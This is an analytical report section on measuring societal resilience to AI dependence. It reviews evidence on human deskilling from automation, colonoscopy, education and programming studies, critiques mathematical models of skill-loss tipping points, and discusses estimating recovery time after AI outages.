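Dependence makes a poor state variable because little pulls it back to a usual level. For example, a firm that uses more AI than it did last year doesn't rehire clerks to compensate. Dependence works better as a control parameter, and it seems to change more slowly than AI capability. At the growth rate in the Census data, adoption doubles in about 21 months. Under the rule that a state variable should recover ten times faster than the control parameter changes, the state variable would have about nine weeks to recover, compared with 11 days when the control parameter is METR's time horizon. But adoption is only one factor in dependence. If integration also doubled in 21 months, their product would double in about ten and a half months.

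The claim that dependence seldom falls also rests on a short record. Under the old Census question, reported use among the largest businesses fell from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic's measure of automation fell in some traffic the following winter. Either drop could be noise or a change in who was using what. The stronger reason to expect that dependence will seldom fall is that substitutes for AI are easier to dismantle than to rebuild.

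The more a hospital depends on AI, the more it loses by switching the AI off. Suppose each of the two hospitals suspects a fault in its AI that would do as much harm as closing for a day. Switching the AI off for that day would lose a share D of the day's services, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the fault is greater than D. Hospital A should switch off if that probability is 6%, while hospital B should wait until the fault is more likely than not. Both may be making sensible decisions, but hospital B will run a faulty system far more often. If the fault would do half as much harm, hospital B's threshold would exceed 100%, and it would keep the AI on even if it were certain of the fault.

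Dependence can also make a reversible failure irreversible, as phosphorus in a lake's sediment can. The review team described earlier slows from 10 items a day to 8 once its backlog passes 50. With 9 items arriving each day, its managers then have to turn away more than one in nine to shrink the backlog. If users depend on the reviews too much to give up even one in nine, the backlog keeps growing unless the team finds more reviewers. But a backlog of 40 clears equally fast however dependent users are, so measuring its recovery would give no warning.

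### Electricity, the internet and AI

People in rich countries depend on electricity for almost everything, and increasingly on the internet, but they have not lost control over the course of events as a result. By the index above, a modern hospital's dependence on the grid would be close to 1 without its generators. Dependence led people to strengthen their control by building generators, setting safety standards and creating regulators. Financial regulators are now responding similarly to dependence on cloud suppliers.

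The example of electricity is a strong objection to treating high dependence as a sign of lost control. A society can have a D close to 1 for electricity and still choose how its power stations run. People rarely need to give up electricity to correct a problem with it, because they can shut down one plant and draw power from another. If people can always replace a bad AI model with a good one in the same way, high dependence on AI may be no more dangerous than high dependence on electricity.

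Dependence on AI would differ from dependence on electricity if replacing a faulty system stopped working. Power from one plant can substitute for power from another, and a power failure is usually obvious. An AI model can keep producing plausible work after its judgment has gone wrong, and its replacement may share the fault. AI can also take over the work of deciding whether AI is safe. A grid engineer uses electricity to run the control room but still decides independently whether to shut down the plant, which is harder for an official who relies on AI to analyse evidence about AI.

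This comparison is therefore a reason to calculate D separately for the activities through which people supervise and correct AI, such as reviewing code, investigating incidents and preparing decisions to withdraw a model. A country could tolerate a high D for translation but only a low one for these activities. Grid operators make a similar distinction. They keep some power stations that can restart without outside electricity, because otherwise a total blackout could last indefinitely. An equivalent for AI would need people who can investigate a failure while every model they might suspect is switched off, and records and tools they can use under those conditions.

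## What happens to human skill when AI does the work

People who investigate an AI failure without help from AI must rely on unaided skill, which is how well they do a task when AI is not available. Resilience depends partly on this skill because it limits how large a failure people can absorb by taking over the work. It also affects whether they notice the failure, since someone who does a task badly is usually a poor judge of how well an AI has done it. If skill fades while AI does the work, resilience can decline for years without any visible problem.

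### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers who automate a plant usually leave its operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but automation makes people worse at both tasks.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner when they have to take over. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

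Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions one by one, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists and each year replaces two of the older ones with people who trained using AI. After five years, half its radiologists may never have read scans without AI, even though no individual has lost any skill.

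The suggested remedy was for operators to practice, either by running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or by using a simulator. Operators of reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later led to incidents and accidents.

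### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises simulator research by Casner and Schooler on pilots who flew by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. The pilots largely kept their hand-flying skill, but 38% to 44% failed basic tests of situational awareness, which is knowing what the aircraft is doing and what will happen next. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since pilots still fly by hand sometimes but leave almost all of the routine thinking to the automation. Hand-flying may also be a more durable skill.

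The failure rates don't measure how much skill any pilot had lost, because a small loss can push many people just below a pass mark. Park and colleagues nonetheless treat a 38% failure rate as roughly a 38% fall in capability, reasoning that the pilots had once mastered these tasks.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they can cope when it fails. If the simulator results are right, pilots who fly by hand also need to practise navigating and planning without automation, because those are the skills that faded.

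### Two colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

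In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

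The doctors' results with the AI switched on are also puzzling. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Different patients, more hurried doctors, or a loss of skill too large for the AI to make up could explain why detection rates after the AI's introduction were low both with and without it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a related but less well-tested measure.

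| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This estimate accounts for differences between doctors but not between patients. The interval excludes a fall as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found on the same basis, an odds ratio of 0.70, but it doesn't exclude a smaller fall.

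Timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI. It did not improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were averse to using it.

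### Students and programmers who learn with AI

Learners face a different risk from experts, because they may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed mathematics, practised on problems and then sat an exam without aids. The team assigned whole classes to practise with their books alone, with a chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutor version that had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

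During practice, the chat group scored 48% higher than the group with books, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chat group scored 17% lower than the group with books. The tutor group scored about the same as the group with books, so the hints removed nearly all the harm but produced no lasting gain.

The chat group did not think they had learned less. If professionals are equally unaware, asking them whether their skills have declined will not reveal much. The experiment's main weakness is that each exam came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the gap would have grown or closed over the following months.

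*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county to compare students who started using AI with those who never did. Within about six months of starting, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18%, and these losses took about two years to reach their full size.

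About 81% of the AI users finished homework so quickly and with such high marks that the AI was probably doing it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The Decoder reports that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

These students chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates, although teachers had told them to look up the date they registered for their AI tools. Losing interest in school might lead a student both to take up AI and to do worse. Strömberg and colleagues answer that users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and that only five students without AI ever had a fall this large. That makes a common outside cause unlikely, though the result comes from a single county.

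Evidence about programmers is thinner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), as evidence on deskilling but describes it as limited by a small sample. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this did not hold for those on the rosters of elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The study is observational, so they may also have been people who would improve with any tool.

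### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran experiments to test whether AI affects people's willingness to try. In the first, 354 Americans recruited online worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three, that group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the group that never had AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Some of that gap came from how the team excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a cutoff that weak participants could easily clear if they had AI. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant.

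In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This fits the results from the Turkish tutor, but these people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access to it but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. The AI is very unlikely to have caused that difference, so the groups probably differed in ways that didn't show up on the easy first test.

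### Lost, never acquired or withheld

The AI group may have scored lower without help because they had practised less during the session, or because they were less willing to work once the help was gone. Both explanations are more plausible than people forgetting how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. People can score low without help because they have lost a skill, never acquired it, or still have it but don't make the effort. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* uses "deskilling" only for the loss of competence that people already had, but public discussion often uses it for all three.

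Each cause calls for a different remedy. People who are withholding effort might resume it the same day if the stakes were high enough. A lost skill needs refresher practice, and a skill that nobody acquired needs full training, possibly from teachers who have retired.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to test everyone without AI, randomly assign some of them to work with AI for several months, and then test everyone without AI again. In the final test, they would also offer a randomly chosen half of each group a large reward for doing well. The scores below are illustrative.

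| Group | Unaided score at start | Final score, no reward | Final score, large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Experts who lost skill | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| Experts who withheld effort | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Beginners without AI | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Beginners who failed to acquire skill | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The starting test is the only evidence that the beginners who used AI improved, though by less than the others. The reward was needed to distinguish experts who had lost skill from those who withheld effort.

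Existing studies use parts of this design. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues recorded skipped problems as a measure of effort separate from ability. This measure is useful but imperfect, because people who can't solve a problem have more reason to skip it. Participants' pay did not depend on their scores, so these experiments can't show how people would perform when the result mattered to them.

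The entrance exams in the Chinese data decide which high school or college a student can attend, so few students would hold back on them. Failure to learn best explains the Chinese losses, and probably the Turkish ones too, since the exams there counted towards students' grades.

The colonoscopy result, the one people most often call deskilling, may have more to do with effort than with lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment on breast scans in which doctors detected less when they merely expected AI support. Reduced effort would also fit the Norwegian finding of no lasting harm.

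### Whether freed time builds other skills

A common reply is that people who hand one task to AI can use the time to improve at another. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Kestin and others in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a purpose-built AI tutor than in a well-taught class. People may also get better at learning with AI. In the Chinese data, the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025.

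But in ordinary schools, the same data count against the reply. AI users saved 19 minutes per assignment, but their scores fell in languages, in science and mathematics, and most of all in social science. They may have used the time to learn something the exams don't cover, such as how to use AI, but nobody measured that.

Resilience also depends on which skills people gain. If a radiologist stops reading scans and becomes an excellent manager, the hospital may be better off on a normal day, but it has one fewer person who can read scans when the AI fails or notice when the AI misreads them.

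### What nobody has measured

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap. Experiments can measure whether people acquire skills, but only on a small scale. The large datasets on AI adoption show how people use the skills they already have. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) also caution that short experiments do not establish lasting losses.

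To measure skill loss, researchers would need to test AI users without AI several times a year for years, alongside similar people who don't use it. This would still miss Bainbridge's generational problem, in which every individual keeps their skill while the institution loses it. To detect that, researchers would also need to give each new group of trainees the test that earlier groups took at the same stage. None of the experiments described here tested whether people who rely on AI become worse at catching its mistakes, which is the skill that matters most for oversight.

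The largest gap in the evidence for using human skill as a state variable is how fast skill returns. Frigerio and colleagues cite research that implies unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months, but that is a rate of decline. Pedersen and colleagues came closest to measuring recovery, but they reported one average for the whole period after the AI was withdrawn, which could hide a month-long dip in the doctors' detection rate followed by a recovery.

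Routine work is also a slow way to measure skill. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a study needs about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it. The 19 Polish doctors took three months to do 795, so a single measurement takes too long to track a recovery that lasts a few weeks. Testing doctors on a standard set of recorded examinations with known adenomas would be much faster, since a doctor could review dozens in an afternoon, but the set would need a steady supply of new recordings so that nobody could learn the answers.

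## Models in which AI use and skill loss reinforce each other

AI is more attractive to people with less skill, and using it means they practise less and lose more skill. If this feedback is strong enough, a population has two stable states, one in which people keep their skills and use little AI, and one in which they depend on it. Three models from 2026 give the conditions under which a population would tip from the first state into the second. Each has a different control parameter: how well AI performs, how much people gain by using it, or how easily they can get it.

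### Skill and delegation in two equations

Park and colleagues describe a population by its average skill H and the share D of tasks it delegates to AI. Both lie between 0 and 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)·[γ(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β through the tasks they delegate. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and the constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn even with no skill left. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's performance K exceeds people's skill and when many others delegate. K is the ratio of the AI's performance to a human expert's, so at K = 1 the two are equal.

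For any K below 1 there are two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. At K = 1 the first state becomes unstable, and above that everyone ends up in the second.

Park and colleagues think the danger starts at a lower K. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some randomness in how each person's skill and delegation changed, and recorded the average skill at the end. This average was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call the steepest point of this decline, near K = 0.85, the critical threshold.

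To place real AI models on the scale, they divided each model's score by the expert score on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) and averaged the ratios, capping each at 1. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4 scored 0.86. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both reached 0.94 in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure, leading models have been clearly above the threshold since 2024.

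### Is there a threshold at 0.85?

The steepest point of a curve is weak evidence of a tipping point, because a smooth decline also has a steepest point. Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random variation, which can push people out of the skilled state before it disappears. But the result also depends on where people start. Everyone in the simulation began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks, so any AI with K above 0.8 outperformed the average person from the first step.

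In the two equations, with K at 0.85 and the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), a population that starts at that point ends up delegating everything, while one that starts with the same 10% delegation but full skill goes back to doing all its own work.

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) proved a more general version of this result for a similar pair of equations. In their model, better AI gradually enlarges the set of starting points that lead to dependence, and each combination of skill and reliance has its own tipping point. Beginners tip into dependence at lower levels of delegation than experts do. If their model is right, no single level of AI capability is the tipping point for a whole society.

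The performance ratio is also a poor scale for AI that is still improving. GPT-4.1 was only 0.04 below the cap, yet METR's time horizons grew about eightfold between January and November 2026. The result for GPT-4 also depends on which estimate of its bar exam score is used. A lower estimate, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, reduces its average to 0.83, below the threshold.

The model's most impressive-looking evidence is a fit to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the first equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation. That count seems to leave out the starting score the equation needs for each country, although the rival models were penalized for theirs. The fit also uses the share of people on the internet in place of delegation to AI, and the scores end before chatbots were in wide use.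 It does not use K or the second equation. Without the second equation there is no feedback and only one stable state, so even a perfect fit could not show whether a threshold exists.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of skill decay but not its two stable states or its threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis". Even the decay rates are uncertain, since each comes from a single measured decline. One of these is the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, which may not reflect lost skill at all.

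### Skill returns if people stop delegating

According to Park and colleagues, a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They reason that people with almost no skill learn very slowly, on a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α. With α = 0.05, that is 2,000 steps, which is also their estimate of how long skill would take to rise from 0 to 0.5.

This would be roughly right if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start, but in their own equation it speeds up as skill grows. With D = 0, the time to get from 0 to 0.5 is

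t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)],

which is about 4.6/α, or 92 steps. Elsewhere in the paper they report a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which is what the equation gives for a climb from 0.01 to 0.5. Losing the skill takes longer than that. Under full delegation, a fall from 1 to 0.01 takes about 154 steps.

The lock-in must therefore come mainly from people continuing to delegate. In the second equation, social pressure keeps full delegation stable even if K falls to zero, so people would keep handing all their work to an AI that could do none of it. This seems implausible if the AI has plainly stopped working, but more plausible if it has become somewhat worse. Huang and Vishnoi's result also suggests that the lock-in depends on how people delegate. When they hold delegation fixed, skill settles at a single level, and two stable states appear only when people adjust their delegation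 to how well the AI performs.

Whether people could stop using AI depends on societal dependence as well as skill. A hospital might need no more than a year to retrain its radiologists to work without AI, but be unable to spare them from AI-assisted work for that long.

### Simulated outages and practice rules

In the same simulation, people ended with more skill when their AI sometimes failed, because each failure forced them to practise. At K = 0.9, they ended with a skill of 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35, or 2.7 times as much, if it failed at random in 25% of steps.

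Compulsory practice had a similar effect. Requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, a 92% increase, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. The 0.16 baseline is higher here because these runs already included AI failures in 5% of steps.

The percentages make the results look better than they are, because everyone began with a skill of about 0.8 and still lost more than half of it under the 20% rule. The simulation also ignores any harm an outage does to people who can't manage without AI, which would be greatest for the least skilled. That harm is a reason to schedule practice rather than welcome outages. Because all the runs began with fairly skilled people, they test whether practice preserves skill, not whether it can restore it.

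Park and colleagues also modeled people spending the time AI saved them on a second skill. Total skill rose modestly while AI was good at only the first task, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both tasks.

### When people copy whoever does better

Frigerio and colleagues model the choice to use AI as something that spreads by imitation. If expert work without AI is worth 1, the two options are worth

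working alone: s

working with AI: b − c·x

Here, s is the person's unaided skill, b is the benefit of AI and x is the share of people who use it. The term c·x is a crowding penalty, because AI-assisted work becomes less original, and so less valuable, as more people use the same tools. People compare themselves with randomly chosen others and tend to copy those who do better. They also switch between using AI and working alone at random, at a small rate m. Skill rises towards 1 in people who work alone and falls towards a floor η in people who use AI.

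Let Γ = (1 − η) − c, which is the skill lost through AI use minus the cost of crowding. For adoption to stay at x, the benefit has to be

b = 1 − Γx + m(2x − 1)/[x(1 − x)].

Two stable states exist only if this curve slopes downwards somewhere, which requires Γ to exceed m·[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²] for some x. The expression in brackets is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 8, so the condition is Γ > 8m. Skill loss must outweigh crowding by enough that random switching doesn't merge the two states into one.

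In the worked example, c = 0.25, m = 0.002 and AI users eventually lose all their skill. As the benefit of AI, b, slowly rises, adoption grows to about 5%, then jumps to more than 99% at b = 0.925. If the benefit then falls, people keep using AI until b reaches 0.325, almost two thirds below the level at which adoption jumped.

Whether real workplaces have already passed such a point depends on what x measures. Far more than 5% of US businesses use AI, but the share of all work done with AI may still be small.

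### Experts who keep working alone

The worked example assumes everyone has the average skill level. But people who have worked alone for years are better than average, and AI users compare themselves with them. If these people keep working alone, doing so still looks attractive after average skill has collapsed, which weakens the lock-in.

Frigerio and colleagues define ρ as the speed at which skills adapt divided by the speed at which people switch between the two ways of working. Γ becomes (1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c. At ρ = 1, the jump up comes at a benefit of 0.96 and the jump back at 0.79, so the loop is much narrower than before. It disappears when ρ exceeds about 2.8. The drawback is inequality, since the population splits into experts and people with almost no skill. That may be better for oversight, because a hospital with ten expert radiologists and ten who depend on AI still has someone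 who can recognise a badly read scan, while a hospital with twenty mediocre radiologists may not.

More varied AI output has the opposite effect. When everyone's AI-assisted work looks alike, people have a reason to stop using AI so they can stand out, and more varied output weakens that reason. With ρ = 1, cutting the crowding cost c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the benefit at which people stop using AI from 0.79 to 0.65, but hardly changes the point at which they first adopt it. This matters mainly in work that rewards originality, such as fiction or research, and less in work such as reading scans.

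The follow-up *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models the return from AI dependence in more detail and leaves out crowding. Someone who gives up AI after long use starts with almost no skill, and others will copy them only if they relearn enough before going back to AI. How easily a fully dependent population can return therefore depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot. With Lambiotte's default values, a few people who give up AI can lead the rest to do the same only if AI's benefit is below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that limit to 0.49.

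A survey that reports only adoption and average skill can also miss which way a population is going. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6. Those in which non-users held the skill returned to working alone, while those in which AI users held it ended up fully dependent. Skill held by non-users counted about three times as much towards a return as the same amount held by AI users.

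In Lambiotte's model, a temporary increase in the benefit of AI can be enough to cause lock-in. Lambiotte doubled the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 0.6. The population stayed dependent on AI if the increase lasted longer than about 16 time units. That would be about 16 weeks if people reconsider their use of AI once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks.

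These results all come from equations and simulated people. The models also assume that AI-assisted work is worth the same whoever does it. If experts get more out of AI than beginners do, for example because they catch its mistakes, losing skill would also make AI less useful, which could weaken the feedback.

### Availability and the cost of skill

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, follows a single user and takes the availability of the tool, a, as the control parameter. With H for skill and R for reliance, the equations are

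dH/dt = r(1 − R)(T − H) − μRH

dR/dt = g·a·σ(H)·(1 − R) − [q(1 − a) + e]·R

The function σ rises steeply from 0 to 1 as skill falls below 0.5, so people with less skill are more tempted to rely on the tool. Reliance fades at a rate set by q when the tool is unavailable, and slowly, at the rate e, when it is available. T is the tool's transparency, the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct in their own head. A map is transparent in this sense, but satellite navigation is not, because it only gives instructions.

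With a fully transparent tool and Krakauer's illustrative values, a well-trained user keeps their skill until availability reaches 0.87. Their skill then collapses to about 0.07 and recovers only if availability falls below 0.38. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent as soon as availability passes 0.38. If the tool is too opaque, even an expert's skill collapses. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before AI coding tools.

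The meaning of the availability scale is unclear, though. Krakauer points to adults who learned arithmetic as children and can still do it by hand. But most of them now carry a calculator all day, and when availability is above 0.87 the model has no skilled state, even for people who were well trained. The example fits the model only if a tool that is always within reach counts as less than 0.87 available.

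A second parameter is the cost of acquiring and maintaining the skill. As this cost rises, the collapse happens at lower availability and the gap between the two thresholds narrows. At a cost of about 0.86 on the model's scale, the gap closes and hysteresis disappears. Skill is then lower at every level of availability, and no amount of earlier training restores it, so people can become badly dependent on AI without passing a tipping point.

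Krakauer also argues that people could permanently lose the choice of goals to AI. If a goal is uncertain and the AI is better at working out what to aim for, the AI will take over that choice, and people won't be able to take it back if the AI's reasoning is too large for them to learn. This comes closest to an AI point of no return, but the model assumes its conclusion by assigning the choice to whichever of the two would finish the task sooner. People often keep a decision for other reasons, as when a patient chooses between treatments that a doctor understands better.

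### What the three models would have us watch

| Model | Control parameter | State variables | Skilled state disappears at | People return to it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | AI performance relative to an expert | Skill and delegation | 1 | No value |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Benefit of AI relative to expert work | Skill and adoption | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Krakauer | Availability of the tool | Skill and reliance | 0.87 | 0.38 |

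The first two control parameters are nearly the same, and the models agree more than they appear to in the table. Lambiotte found that if people switch only by imitation, a population of experts adopts AI only once AI is worth more than expert work, which corresponds to a threshold of K = 1. The threshold falls to 0.91 if 0.5% of decisions are random experiments, and to 0.82 if 2% are. A threshold somewhat below 1 is therefore plausible, but its value depends on how often people try AI for reasons other than its quality, which nobody has measured.

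Unaided skill is a disappointing state variable in these models because it recovers too slowly. Krakauer fitted a curve to published data on skill decay and found that unused cognitive skills have a half-life of about 48 days. The table below applies that half-life to Frigerio and colleagues' worked example, in which people relearn as fast as they forget.

| Benefit of AI | Adoption | Return time of the whole system | Return time of a brief surge in AI use |
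|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 70 days | 9 days |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 74 days | 18 days |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 115 days | 39 days |
| 0.92 | 3.7% | 259 days | 56 days |

The whole system, including skill, hardly slows down until the benefit is close to 0.925. Even at the start, the return time is 70 days, so people's skills could keep up with the benefit of AI only if it took about two years to change substantially.

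AI use gives an earlier sign. The last column shows how long use takes to fall back after a surge too short to affect anyone's skills, such as a free trial. At a benefit of 0.8, that time has doubled, while the return time of the whole system has barely changed. The other two models have the same feature. In Park and colleagues' equations, the return time of a small surge in delegation more than triples as K goes from 0.5 to 0.85. In Krakauer's model, a surge in reliance subsides more slowly as the tool becomes more available. Companies that sell AI could look for this slowing in their usage records, if they can separate a temporary surge from the general growth in use.

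### How to tell a threshold from gradual decline

Park and colleagues suggest testing their model by checking whether skill falls abruptly as AI performance rises and whether it fails to recover once AI is gone. The second test won't work, because in their own equation people relearn at a reasonable speed when they stop delegating. The other two models also predict recovery without AI, as does the ordinary view that skills fade with disuse and return with practice.

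The two models make different predictions about people who can still use AI. If skill declines gradually, it eventually depends only on how available AI is now. If skill has two stable states, it also depends on the past, so two similar people with the same access can stay at different skill levels indefinitely. Krakauer proposes raising a tool's availability until people lose the skill, then lowering it to see whether the skill returns at the same availability at which they lost it.

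Slow relearning could produce a similar result, since skill would lag behind AI availability in both directions. To rule that out, researchers would have to wait at each level of availability until skill had settled. With a half-life of 48 days, skill takes about 160 days to move 90% of the way to its new level, so an experiment with five steps up and four down would last about four years.

A shorter design would give one group unlimited AI and another group none for several months, then give both groups AI three days a week. Researchers would test everyone's unaided skill every month. The two groups' scores should converge if skill declines gradually and stay apart if there are two stable states. Participants would have to choose how much to use AI on the days they had it, because fixing their use would remove the feedback that the experiment is meant to detect. Three days a week might fall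 outside the range in which both states exist, so researchers would need to try several levels of access before concluding that there was no threshold.

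## Recovery time after outages, rollbacks and withdrawals

Recovery time is the most direct measure of resilience because it shows how well people coped when they lost AI, whereas adoption, dependence and unaided skill only help to predict this. Outages, bans and recalls also let researchers study the loss of AI without running experiments that take it away for months, which are slow and expensive.

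Recovery time after an AI outage can mean either how long the provider takes to restore service or how long users take to regain their usual output while the AI is still unavailable. Only the second measures society's resilience. If a provider always restores service within an hour, its customers may never find out that they could not manage a week without it. In simulations, populations kept more skill when their AI sometimes failed, so faster repairs could even make users less resilient.

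### Estimating a recovery rate

Suppose a firm loses its AI, and its output is 20% below normal on the first day and 10% below normal five days later. Output is the state variable here. If the shortfall shrinks exponentially, its recovery rate is

k = ln(20/10)/5 = ln 2/5 ≈ 0.14 a day,

which gives a return time of about seven days. If the shortfall takes ten days to halve after a later event of the same size, k has halved to 0.07 and the return time has doubled to 14 days. In the fold equation, that would mean the firm had covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold since the first event. Output would also now recover too slowly to give warning of a pressure that grows as fast as METR's time horizon.

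Two events are not enough to show that k had fallen, because output also varies for other reasons. If those variations have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 for the first estimate of k and about 0.04 for the second, so the difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about four comparable events from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that k had halved.

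The events being compared have to be similar in size because large shocks take longer to fade. In the fold equation, a shock that pushes the system two thirds of the way to the edge of its basin takes twice as long to halve as a very small one, even if the control parameter is the same. One unusually bad outage could therefore be mistaken for a loss of resilience.

The estimate also depends on the level output is returning to. If the firm can reach only 95% of its normal output without AI, the recoverable part of the shortfall falls from 15 points to 5, and k is 0.22 instead of 0.14. The remaining 5% reflects the firm's dependence on AI, which waiting longer would not reduce.

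### How fast providers restore service

Even when measured from the provider's side, one outage can have several recovery times. On September 29, 2026, many people lost access to Claude. Anthropic's status log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), records that errors began at 14:00 UTC and that engineers had mitigated them by 14:36. A second fault still kept many users from signing in or starting new chats, and most services had recovered by 14:59. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) reports that the incident was over by 16:27. The outage lasted 36 minutes, 59 minutes or almost two and a half hours, depending on what counts as recovery.

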